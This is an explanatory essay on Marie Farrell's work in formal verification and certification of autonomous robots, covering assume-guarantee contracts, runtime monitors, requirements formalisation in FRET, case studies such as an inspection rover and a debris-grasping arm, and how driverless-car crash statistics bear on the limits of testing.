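# Marie Farrell's case for rigorous assurance and certification of autonomous systems

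## What Farrell argues, and why testing alone is not enough

Marie Farrell is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who works on formal verification, the use of mathematics to check that software does what its makers intend. Most of her work concerns autonomous systems, which make decisions and act on them without human intervention, and especially robots for space and nuclear sites. She and her co-authors argue that such systems need mathematically rigorous checks, that no single technique can check a whole robot, and that the results must give regulators evidence they can trace and judge.

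Farrell finished her doctorate at Maynooth University in Ireland in 2017. It dealt with Event-B, a language for describing software in set theory and refining the description step by step towards code. She gave Event-B a semantics in the theory of institutions, a mathematical framework for relating one logical language to another, so that engineers could combine a description in Event-B with descriptions in other languages and keep the meaning of each. Work on robots also requires combining descriptions in different languages, on a larger scale. From 2018 to 2020 she worked at the Universities of Liverpool and Manchester for FAIR-SPACE, a publicly funded British research hub for space robotics, and took part in two sister hubs, RAIN for nuclear sites and ORCA for offshore ones. She then returned to Maynooth for VALU3S, a European project in which she drew up and verified requirements for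 the software that controls an aircraft engine. Since 2022 she has held a fellowship on space robots, funded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and due to run until 2027. The Academy describes its aim as new ways of "describing, analysing, and assuring" how such robots behave on their own. Farrell's web page lists her present post as Research Fellow (Lecturer).

### The terms, with one robot as the example

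In her talk *Strong Software Reliability for Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell (2023) used an example from a future village on the Moon, "Robots should always maintain a safe distance from astronauts." Nobody can check this requirement as written, because it doesn't say what distance is safe or under what conditions the requirement must hold. A specification states precisely what a system must do and under what assumptions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the engineers choose a minimum distance of two metres and assume that astronauts never move faster than a brisk walk. In temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events, the requirement becomes G(d ≥ 2), meaning that the distance d is at least two metres at every moment. A timed version could also require the robot to stop within one second whenever d falls below three metres. FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements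 Elicitation Tool, produces such formulas from sentences in structured English.

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for writing specifications and for checking that software, or a model of it, meets them. In model checking, a program searches every possible state of a model, such as a particular position of the robot and astronaut and a particular battery level, for one that violates the property. Theorem proving establishes the property by a logical proof that a machine checks. It can cover infinitely many states at once, but usually takes an expert to carry out. Runtime verification happens while the robot works. A small separate program, called a monitor, reads the distance, checks it against the formula, and raises an alarm or stops the robot if the distance violates it.

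The robot's camera probably feeds a neural network, a learned component whose behaviour comes from training on data. A planner then chooses the path. An assume-guarantee contract states which properties a component will ensure if certain other properties hold. For example, the planner might guarantee that the robot stays at least 2.2 metres from the astronaut's reported position, assuming that the vision system reports that position to within 20 centimetres. If both components meet their contracts, the true distance never drops below two metres. One engineer can then model-check the planner while another tests the vision system on thousands of images. This approach is called heterogeneous verification. It combines results from different techniques, formal and non-formal, applied to different parts of a system or to the same part.

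A model or simulation still differs from the physical robot working in dust and low sun, a difference known as the reality gap. Before anyone lets the robot near people, its makers assemble their evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system has a required property. When that property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Certification follows if a regulator or authorised body formally accepts that the system meets the rules for its use.

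### The claims and who makes them

Farrell's broadest claim is that autonomous systems need strong guarantees in safety-critical settings, where a failure can injure or kill. She and Matt Luckcuck, then her colleague at Maynooth, made this claim in an article for VALU3S written some time after October 2021. They reason that an autonomous system plans and reacts without a person intervening, in surroundings that may change in ways its designers did not predict. They compare checking the system's decisions to the test a person passes before flying a plane or driving a car. The comparison is slightly awkward for their argument, because a driving examiner samples an hour of behaviour without proving anything.

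In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell, Louise Dennis, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher write that testing and simulation alone can neither ensure that an autonomous robot is correct nor supply enough evidence to certify it. They grant that people accept testing as enough for many engineered systems, "either through real deployment or via simulation". They argue that robots differ because they depend so heavily on sophisticated control and decision-making software, and because people increasingly use them where failure is dangerous. They add that field tests early in development can be infeasible or dangerous. These claims are premises of the survey rather than results, since it catalogues research in formal methods and does not measure how many faults testing misses.

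Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, gave a further reason why no single formal method covers a robot. A typical robot is at once an embedded system, a real-time system, a hybrid of discrete decisions and continuous motion, and often an adaptive system, and engineers have separate techniques for each. The techniques also have different limitations. Model checking is automatic, but the number of states multiplies with every variable. The 2019 survey mentions a domestic assistant robot for which checking each safety property took about ten gigabytes of memory. Theorem proving avoids this growth in states but requires specialist skill. Both papers cite an older comparison of four formal languages for describing robot swarms, which concluded that none was sufficient on its own and recommended a combination.

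Practice lagged well behind. Luckcuck and colleagues looked at 156 papers, most of them from the decade before May 2018, and judged 63 to be in scope. They counted 32 uses of model checking, three of theorem proving, three of runtime monitoring and eight of integrated methods, with some papers using more than one approach. They found no general way of integrating formal methods for robots, only combinations that researchers had built for individual cases. They also suspected that model checking was the most used because it is automatic and easy to explain, but those qualities are little evidence that it is the right tool.

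Luckcuck and Farrell also want designers to consider early on how they implement a robot's autonomy, because makers who leave verification until the end may find that they have built something nobody can verify. Symbolic software, which reasons with explicit goals and rules, is often easier to check than a learned component, and they write that designers should not "squander" the chance to check a system's decisions. However, learned components usually scale better, and for tasks such as vision a designer may have no good symbolic alternative.

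Lastly, the people who approve a robot must be able to understand the evidence. In 2018 Farrell and colleagues complained that no guidelines helped developers choose a formal method, and that regulators often hesitated to suggest one. Luckcuck and Farrell say that regulators need to learn what autonomous systems can and cannot do, and that verification specialists need to work with regulators so that they can understand the proofs they read.

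### From "only" to "which questions"

The tone of these works has changed over eight years. In the 2018 position paper, which Farrell presented at a conference on integrated formal methods, robotics is an area where "only *integrated* formal methods will suffice". In the VALU3S article, formal methods are "not a silver bullet" and should be used alongside other techniques. In her 2023 talks, Farrell said that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unsolved" and that "heterogeneous/corroborative verification is the way forward", where corroborative means that the results of one technique are used to check those of another. She built the talks around two questions, what should I verify and what can I verify, and the first comes before any choice of method.

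The most cautious wording is in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a June 2024 workshop in the Netherlands attended by about 30 researchers and practitioners. It says the field should first ask which questions formal methods are best suited to answer, "rather than assuming that formal methods are always the answer." The participants thought formal methods will sometimes give strong guarantees about selected components or decision-making layers, and will sometimes be most useful alongside testing, simulation, monitoring or a safety argument. They left open the question of how many tests are enough, and wondered whether AI techniques should for now stay out of the safety-critical parts of some systems.

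Farrell and colleagues had already said in the 2018 paper that testing and simulation play an important role and belong alongside formal methods, so this does not quite read as a retreat. They suggested testing for a vision component, statistical analysis for a learning component, and model checking for the decision-maker. The 2026 report still says that autonomous robots need several formal methods in combination, and it cites the 2018 paper for this. Audience also explains part of the difference, since a position paper for formal methods specialists has good reason to be bolder than a document that 30 people must be able to accept. But the burden of proof did change, because the 2018 paper argued that formal methods were necessary, while the 2026 workshop asks their advocates to say what these methods add for each part of a system.

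### What testing can establish

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about testing. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per mile, independently from one mile to the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. This means e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / r, or about 3/r, which statisticians call the rule of three.

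Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a single death just to show that they are no worse than the average driver. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to roughly 435 million miles.

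The same calculation requires far fewer test miles for common failures. At a crash rate of four per million miles, 3/r is about 750,000 miles, which a modest fleet can cover in months. Testing is harder when each trial is a whole mission. To show with 95% confidence that a spacecraft has less than a 1% chance of failing per mission, its makers would need about 300 missions without a failure.

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but because of the reality gap they count only as far as the simulator resembles the road. So the arithmetic supports the negative half of Farrell's claim, at least for rare failures, but not the positive half. A proof that the Moon robot's planner keeps 2.2 metres away doesn't estimate how often the robot will hurt someone, because it rests on assumptions about the camera, the motors and the astronaut that somebody has to check by other means. The proof does cover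 every state in the model, including those that random driving might take decades to reach.

### The reply from the driverless fleets

Since 2016, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven enough miles on public roads to build up a safety record. That record is the best available answer to the claim that testing cannot suffice. It addresses the claim directly, because the 2019 survey counted real deployment as a form of testing.

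The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel with human benchmarks derived from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Kusano works for Waymo, so outside checks are useful. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational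 Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population.

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported a still larger running total from the company itself: 271 million miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but average American drivers would have had only about three deaths over it, so deaths can still barely be compared. Serious-injury crashes are more common and need far fewer miles. Waymo puts the human benchmark at 0.21 such crashes per million miles, and at that rate 3/r is about 14 million miles, which the fleet passed long ago.

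None of these figures rests on a formal proof. The 2019 claim is too strong if "enough" means enough to show that a car seriously injures fewer people than human drivers do, because road evidence has shown this for one company in the cities where it operates. The claim stands if "enough" means enough to show that the software is correct, the word Luckcuck and colleagues used, though a passenger may care more about injuries than correctness. The 2026 workshop report treats this question rather too briefly. In it, Farrell and colleagues describe driverless cars in certain cities as "relatively controlled experiments" in which "accidents still happen", four months after Waymo had passed 200 million miles.

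Such a record, however, can be built only after the public has shared the road with the system, and one company's record is not evidence that another's software is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It showed six of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Their study supports testing before deployment. It is also consistent with the arithmetic, since a short test is enough to reject a bad system but accepting a good one takes a very long test.

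A fleet's safety record also applies only to the places where it drove. According to Insurance Institute figures reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. Extrapolating from Phoenix would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

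Software changes raise a similar difficulty. The rule of three assumes that r is constant, but a new release may have a different r, so strictly the mileage count should restart at zero with every update. In practice engineers assume that the new version behaves much like the old. This is often reasonable, but they need some argument about the software to justify it, because the mileage alone does not. The workshop participants observed that a change in the system's surroundings can also invalidate verification results, including proofs, and they recommended methods that let engineers recheck only what a change affects. Restarting the mileage count for serious injuries on the road, by contrast, takes another 14 million miles.

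The fleet argument hardly applies to the missions Farrell mostly works on. A spacecraft that grasps a piece of debris may fly only once, and a robot that inspects a radioactive hall has no fleet of identical robots doing the same job elsewhere, so nobody will collect 300 flawless missions for either. The workshop participants expected high-fidelity simulation to be the closest anyone can get to reality before deployment in nuclear and similar settings. Formal models of such places have the same weakness as the simulations, because both require engineers to describe an environment they cannot fully observe beforehand.

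## How different verification methods are combined on one robot

Engineers can combine verification techniques by applying several to the same component and comparing the results, or by choosing a different one for each component and linking the results. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues illustrates the first approach with BERT 2, a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a person assemble a table. BERT 2 should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. Researchers checked the handover with formal verification, simulation tests and experiments on the physical robot, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements behind the others.

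The second approach suits robots because engineers usually build their software from separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, proposed giving every node an assume-guarantee contract written in logic. For a node N with input i and output o, the contract is

A_N(i) ⇒ ◇G_N(o)

which means that if the assumption A holds for the input, the guarantee G will eventually hold for the output. Engineers then check that each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption. In the paper's example, a planetary rover, they would test the vision software, because they may have no access to its code, and prove the planner correct. They would model-check the agent that chooses between plans and test the interface to the motors in simulation.

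### A worked example on nine cells

For example, a rover might operate on a three-by-three grid with cells numbered 1 to 9 row by row. It starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 3, but there is a rock in cell 2. It can move only between cells that share an edge. Simplified contracts for its four nodes could read as follows.

- Vision assumes adequate light, and guarantees a map that marks exactly the cells with obstacles.
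- The planner assumes that the map is correct, and guarantees that none of its plans crosses an obstacle.
- The plan reasoning agent assumes that all the plans it receives are free of obstacles, and guarantees to choose the shortest of them.
- The hardware interface assumes that the chosen plan is free of obstacles, and guarantees that the rover enters only the cells in that plan.

If the light is adequate, the map is correct, so every plan avoids cell 2. The agent chooses one of those plans. For instance, the planner might offer the routes 1-4-5-6-3 and 1-4-7-8-9-6-3, and the agent would take the first. The rover enters only the cells in the chosen plan, so it never hits the rock. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require analysing all four nodes at once.

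Suppose the light is poor and Vision misses the rock. The planner also offers 1-2-3, the agent picks it because it is the shortest, and the rover drives into the rock. The planner, the agent and the interface all still satisfy their contracts, because each contract requires its guarantee only if its assumption holds. Their proofs remain correct but no longer rule out a collision. The agent also makes a collision more likely, because it always takes the shortest route and a missed obstacle tends to open a shortcut.

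The opposite mistake doesn't damage the rover, but it can stop the mission. If Vision reports a rock in cell 4 that isn't there, both exits from cell 1 look blocked and the rover stays where it is. To avoid collisions, the map only has to include every real obstacle, so engineers could write this weaker guarantee into Vision's contract for the collision argument. The word "eventually" in the planner's contract sets no deadline, so a planner that takes an hour to answer still satisfies it.

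### The inspection rover

Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, worked through a fuller example of such a rover. They invented the rover for the study, never fully implemented it, and assumed it would work indoors to keep the environment simple. It explores a square grid and visits every cell where its infrared sensor detects unexpected heat. A goal reasoning agent picks the hottest cell not yet visited, or the charging station if the battery doesn't have enough charge to reach that cell and then the charger. A planner, a plan reasoning agent and a hardware interface do the same jobs as in the example above.

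The team's safety expert first recorded 25 hazards in AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for building assurance cases. The two at the top level were losing the rover and ending the inspection before the rover had visited every hot cell. For each hazard, AdvoCATE drew a diagram with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards in between. One safeguard against a flat battery was to fix the charger's position in advance, so that the rover can always work out whether it has enough charge to get there. The analysis also led the team to add a component that checks the map for contradictions, such as an obstacle on top of the charging station.

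The team derived 28 requirements from the hazards and formalised them all in FRET. CoCoSim, another NASA tool, then translated the rover's design into input for the model checker Kind2, which checked whether each system-level requirement followed from the components' contracts. The team used Event-B for the planner and the plan reasoning agent.

| Requirement | Technique | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
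| The battery never runs out | Kind2, from component contracts | Proof within seconds |
| The rover visits every reachable hot cell | Kind2, from component contracts | Proof for grids up to 4 × 4 only |
| No plan crosses an obstacle | Event-B, on a model of the planner | Proof with no such limit on grid size |
| The rover takes the shortest plan | Event-B, on a model of the plan reasoning agent | Proof with no such limit on grid size |
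| The rover never hits an obstacle | Kind2, from component contracts | No proof, because CoCoSim had no model of Vision |
| The rover is where its software places it | Physical test | Not attempted, as there was no physical rover |

The second row shows how quickly model checking can become impractical. According to a poster on the study by Bourbouh and colleagues, Kind2 needed 9.08 hours to prove that the rover visits every hot cell on a grid of 16 cells. On a grid of 25 cells, it had not produced a result after two days, although checking the battery requirement on that grid took only 4.3 seconds. Event-B avoided the problem because its proofs use sets of cells without listing them.

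The 2021 paper lists six requirements that the team encoded in Event-B, but the tool had to prove only the two in the table, which were invariants. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) show in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* that the other four went into the part of the model that holds axioms, which a prover takes as given.

The most important gap is the missing collision proof, and it occurs at the same point where the nine-cell example failed. The Event-B proof shows that the planner avoids the obstacles it is given, but nobody proved that these include every obstacle or that the rover's estimate of its own position is right. The authors acknowledge that everything depends on that estimate.

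The team combined the results in the assurance case instead of translating one formal language into another. AdvoCATE generated the skeleton of the argument from the hazards, requirements and results. For each system-level requirement that Kind2 had proved, the team argued four further claims: that the formal requirement matches the English one, that CoCoSim can be trusted, that the versions of the design in the different tools agree, and that the result is valid. People compared the models side by side where no automatic check of agreement existed. This method works for tools that have no mathematical translation between them, but the link between their results is only as reliable as the review. The team calls much of this work ad hoc and describes the safety case as interim.

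CoCoSim also needs someone to write down the system-level requirement before it can check anything. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), which reuses the rover as an example, instead derives system properties from the contracts. This is useful when components come from different developers and nobody has yet worked out what they do together.

### Curiosity, and monitors for assumptions

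In an earlier study, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues used runtime monitors, which the inspection rover lacked, to check the assumptions behind a proof. They added a software agent to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover to decide which of four waypoints to visit. They model-checked the agent's program and used a second model checker for the messages between the agent's commands and the wheels, arm and mast. For the agent's response to its surroundings, they used Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, to prove, for instance, that the agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready.

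The Dafny model assumes that wind and radiation readings are never negative, and that a waypoint is fine if both are below 5. A monitor checked these assumptions against the messages in the running simulation. It can raise an alarm when an assumption fails, and engineers can leave it in place after deployment. However, it relies on correct readings, so it would not detect a broken wind sensor that reports calm in a gale. Linking the results of the different tools was left for future work.

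### Grasping space debris

The two rovers existed only as designs or simulations. For *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues had a physical robot arm and an almost finished system. Two of them, Nikos Mavrakis and Yang Gao, had developed its grasping algorithm earlier. In the intended mission, a spacecraft approaches a spent rocket motor, photographs its nozzle with a depth camera, calculates where to grip it, and pulls the motor in. The camera produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. The software filters the cloud, divides the nozzle's surface into smooth patches, calculates a possible grasp for each patch and selects the best.

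Nobody had written detailed requirements for this software, so the team first modelled its architecture in AADL, a standard language for describing hardware and software components and the data that pass between them. They also split one block of the original Python program into two, one that filters the image and one that finds the grasp, so that each could have its own requirements and monitors. They ended with 20 requirements in FRET, grouped under two: the spacecraft shall grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and it shall not collide with the target.

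They then rewrote the two software components in Dafny by hand. Dafny proved that filtering never produces an empty cloud or a larger one, that the program chooses a grasp with the best angle score from those it has calculated, and that it raises a flag when it finds no grasp.

Runtime monitors covered eight requirements, most of which Dafny could not verify. For example, the requirement to capture the target at the best grasp point became the formula "always, if grasp then near". The monitor for it starts with the provisional verdict "satisfied". When a message reports that the gripper has closed, the verdict changes to "violated so far". If the next message shows the gripper near the chosen point, the verdict returns to "satisfied", still provisionally. Otherwise, the violation is final. The team ran the monitors on log files after each experiment, so in this study the monitors could detect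 a fault but could not have stopped the arm.

To test the monitors, the team deliberately set the gripper to 40 newtons, far below the required force, and the target slipped out while the arm was pulling it. The monitors for gripping force and pulling distance both caught the fault. This was the only injected fault the paper describes, and one of the two requirements explicitly forbids it. The experiment therefore shows that the monitors worked, but not how many unexpected faults they would find.

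### The reality gap

Checking the same two requirements also showed a difference between the simulator and the physical testbed, where one robot arm stood in for the spacecraft and another held a 3D-printed nozzle. In simulation the arm pulled the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, as required, but on the testbed its safety mode stopped it sooner. The simulated gripper also applied the required 180 newtons, but the real gripper could not always reach that force, which was its maximum. Both monitors reported violations on the testbed.

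The team changed the requirements to allow a pull as short as 0.2 metres and a force as low as 100 newtons, based on experiments and similar cases. This may well be right, since the equipment could not meet the original figures. However, it also means that the testbed met every requirement in the end partly because the team had fitted the requirements to it. A different arm would fly in space, and someone would have to justify the figures again for it.

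Other requirements held only because of how the team set up the experiment. For example, the target must be motionless before contact, and this held because nobody had set it moving. The authors say that a deployed system would need a way to determine whether the target is motionless, and perhaps a monitor for it. Simulators and testbeds hide such problems in different ways, so passing both is better evidence than passing either alone, but neither set of tests included a tumbling rocket motor.

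### Proofs about models, and programs that differ from them

A similar gap exists between a program and the model that engineers verify in its place. The Python code for grasping calls library functions that Dafny lacks, so Farrell and her co-authors wrote simplified versions. One of them removes distant points from the cloud. To prove that the result is never empty, they made the filter return the original cloud if it would otherwise remove every point. The proof holds for the Dafny version but doesn't show that the Python library behaves the same way. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, which a computer on a spacecraft would round.

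Proving such properties of realistic code is difficult even for specialists. VerifyThis 2022, a program verification competition, included a five-task challenge based on one step of the grasping software, which reduces the number of points in a cloud while preserving its shape. Farrell and colleagues report in their 2025 overview that the best three teams scored two out of five, mainly for showing that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. No team proved that the output was a correct reduction of the input.

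In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) criticize the inspection rover work because its component models in Event-B and Kind2's input language were built by hand from the original design, so experts had to review whether they matched. In their own approach, engineers draw the robot's software as state machines in a language called RoboChart, and tools generate the input for the model checkers from the drawing. The results then go into the assurance case automatically. Their comparison table shows the rover work covering every stage of the process except traceability, though they defined the stages to fit their own approach.

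Automatic translation removes one source of error and makes it much easier to repeat the checks when a design changes, but the code that runs on the robot may still differ from the drawing. Yan and her co-authors tried their approach on four small case studies, which they say do not yet represent industrial scale.

### Whether combined methods find more faults than testing

The three robot studies mostly found faults in the requirements. These are worth finding because a team that tests against a wrong requirement will pass a wrong system. None of the studies reports a software fault that a proof found and testing had missed. They also cannot show how many more faults a combination of methods finds than ordinary testing does, or how much effort that takes, because none had a second team test the same system for the same number of hours.

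*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Drusinsky and colleagues, 2004) compared static analysis (examining code without running it), model checking and runtime verification with traditional testing. According to Farrell and colleagues in the debris paper, each of the three did better than testing at finding concurrency errors, which arise when programs running at the same time interfere with one another. This supports using formal techniques to find these errors, but the study tested each technique separately. Bourbouh and colleagues cite three studies in which static verification and testing together found more errors and proved more properties than a single technique, though these studies concern programs in general, not robots.

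Figures for the time these methods take are even scarcer. Verifying the inspection rover needed four specialists, but the paper doesn't give their hours. Yan and colleagues estimate that putting a requirement into their structured form takes 5 to 10 minutes, and that their tools save the 3 to 10 minutes it takes to write the corresponding formula by hand. This compares two formal workflows and leaves out testing. The case for combining methods therefore rests mainly on the argument that different techniques miss different problems. The argument is good, but these studies would give little help to a manager deciding between a month of proof and another month of testing.

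### Adding up confidence

A team that has tested Vision, proved the planner correct and simulated the motors still has to decide how confident to be in the whole robot. The 2019 paper by Farrell and colleagues suggested a score. It sorted verification techniques into three kinds (testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods) and counted how many of them engineers might apply to each of the rover's four nodes. The planner and the plan reasoning agent got three each, the hardware interface two and Vision one, for a total of 9 out of 12, or 75%.

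This was a first idea, and further work was planned to investigate whether it was suitable. It has an obvious weakness as a measure of safety, because it counts techniques but does not account for what they found or how much depends on each node. Vision has the lowest score, and the nine-cell example shows that a vision mistake can make everything after it fail.

Probability offers a better way to think about a combined figure. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers could put the chance that each of the four contracts holds at 95%. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the argument supports the conclusion with at least 80% confidence. If the figure for Vision were only 60%, the chance that all four hold could not exceed 60%, however good the other proofs were.

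When several techniques check the same component, the benefit depends on how much the faults they miss overlap. Two techniques that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent. But a proof and a simulation based on the same wrong assumptions about the environment will tend to miss the same faults, so the second technique adds almost nothing. Nobody has measured this overlap for the robots described here, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the percentage of faults that a check based on a hand-built model would miss.

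Participants in the June 2024 workshop did not settle how to combine results from different methods. In their report, Farrell and colleagues ask whether different techniques provide different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall figure, and how all the results can support a single argument that withstands challenge. They also ask how engineers can be sure that different techniques are verifying the same property. In the Curiosity study, for example, the model checker proved that if the agent sets off for waypoint A, it will eventually believe it has arrived, whereas a field test would check whether the rover was there.

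## How requirements and proofs become evidence for a regulator

A regulator who receives a proof needs to know why the engineers chose to prove that property and what could go wrong if it were false. The inspection rover's team started from a hazard and went on to a requirement in English, a formal requirement, a verification result and finally a claim in the assurance case. Engineers answer the regulator's questions by recording each of these steps. If the records are traceable, a reader can follow the steps in both directions.

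Traceability has a different use at each step. Linking a requirement to its hazard preserves the reason for the requirement, so that nobody later deletes it as unnecessary. Linking the formal requirement to the English one lets somebody who knows the robot check that the two mean the same thing. Linking the verification result to the formal requirement records which property the tool checked and on which version of the model. If a later check fails, a reviewer can use the link between the claim and the result to find which parts of the argument to reopen.

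Much of the difficulty comes early, in knowing which properties to specify. In their 2025 overview, Farrell and colleagues describe this as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

### The dressing robot

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, November 2026), which Farrell co-wrote with three others, describes these early steps in detail for a robot that helps a person get dressed. The robot identifies a garment, approaches the user and guides an arm into the sleeve. The team began with 146 English requirements from earlier hazard analyses. Those analyses had looked for human mistakes at each stage and for robot actions that might be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value.

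One hazard was that the user gets in the robot's way. The recommendation was to track the user's position, alert the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, so a robot with only one of these measures could have complied. The team split the recommendation into three requirements. The first, which makes the robot pause and remind the user to keep still, was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing. After the team finished splitting and merging, 117 unique formal requirements remained.

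The team kept the identifiers of merged requirements, which matters because the formal version can omit part of the English. In another merged pair, one English requirement was for the robot to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and the other was for it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formal requirement, which covers stopping but not listening.

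The team wrote the formal requirements in FRETISH, FRET's structured English. A FRETISH sentence has up to seven parts, but only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. The requirement that the robot stops moving when it loses track of the user looks like this.

| Field | What it states | In this requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies | Left out, so it applies in all of them |
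| Condition | What triggers the requirement | Upon loss_of_user_tracking |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | Robot |
| Shall | That this is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | Left out |
| Timing | When the response must happen | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy motion_stopped |

If L stands for "the robot has lost track of the user" and S for "the robot has stopped", FRET's translation into temporal logic is

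G((¬L ∧ X L) → X S) ∧ (L → S)

G again means "at every time point", and X means "at the next time point". The first half requires that whenever L is false at one time point and true at the next, S is also true at the next. The second half covers a robot that has already lost track of the user when it starts. "Immediately" means at the same time point in the model. As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that a physical arm stops with no delay.

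The formula also permits something that was probably unintended. Suppose the robot loses the user at the third time point and never finds them again. It stops at the third time point and starts moving at the fourth. The formula is true of this run because L changed from false to true only once, and the robot was stationary at that moment. If the requirement used "whenever" instead of "upon", it would translate to G(L → S), which forbids moving for as long as the user is lost. Another of the 117 requirements may rule out the restart.

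### Putting numbers on "timely"

The formalisation took ten weeks. Two researchers wrote the formal requirements, and two experts, one on the dressing robot and one on FRET, checked every one. Discussing unclear requirements with the dressing expert took about ten hours, or roughly four minutes for each of the original 146 requirements.

Much of the clarification concerned timing. Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately". Another 38 use "before", which sets an order but no deadline, and ten use "within" to set a time limit. Four don't specify timing, so FRET requires only that the response happen eventually.

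The expert used experience from laboratory dressing experiments to define some of the vague English words. A requirement to take corrective action "in a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds", while elsewhere "timely" became five time steps. Thirty seconds may be fine for gripping a sleeve again, but it is far too long when a garment is caught around someone's neck, and the requirement sets the same limit for both.

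The formal requirement replaced detecting potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" with detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. If a robot only just meets this requirement and its misses are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of detecting all of ten potential collisions. A reader of the English version could not have calculated this, and might well have assumed the robot was much more reliable.

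### Contradictions and gaps

FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy all of them at once. It sorts the requirements into connected groups and passes these to Kind2, the model checker from the inspection rover study. Of the groups of safety requirements, Kind2 crashed on one, ran out of time on two, and reported that four failed at the first time point. Three other categories of requirement had the same kind of failure, and one also had several timeouts. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the requirements specify too little about the robot's starting state, and left the repair for later.

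Kind2 also found a real contradiction in the requirements for spoken commands. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Two others require it to use several communication channels before confirming, one when the spoken command is incomplete and the other when background noise is overpowering. If a user mumbles something ambiguous, the robot must confirm immediately but also use several channels first. Kind2 ignores probabilities, so it treated the second and third requirements as absolute, although both require only a probability above 0.9.

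The team proposed changing the first requirement so that the robot uses several channels before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again but did not report the outcome, so the study does not show whether the change removed the conflicts. FRET's "before" restricts what happens ahead of an event without requiring the event, so a robot that never confirms anything would satisfy the new wording. Another requirement is needed to ensure that the robot confirms commands.

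Chakraborty and colleagues checked each category of requirements separately, so a contradiction between a safety requirement and a communication requirement would have gone unnoticed. They did not verify the robot against the 117 requirements or build an assurance case, leaving both to future work.

### The aircraft engine controller

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021) report in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* that formalisation increased the number of requirements for the VALU3S project's engine controller from 14 to 42. The first requirement was that the controller should meet its "control objectives" when sensors are faulty and the pilot is changing the thrust. The team derived three more specific requirements from a test case supplied by the industrial partner, which described a particular sensor error, a change in the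 pilot's input and the thrust that should result. In total, test cases and meetings with the partner's engineers produced 28 additional requirements. The dressing requirements came from many separate hazards and overlapped, whereas the engine requirements were few and general, so the number of formal requirements does not show how thorough a team has been.

FRET records each addition as a "child" of the original requirement, but it does not check that the children together are equivalent to the parent. A reviewer still has to judge whether this traceability link is right.

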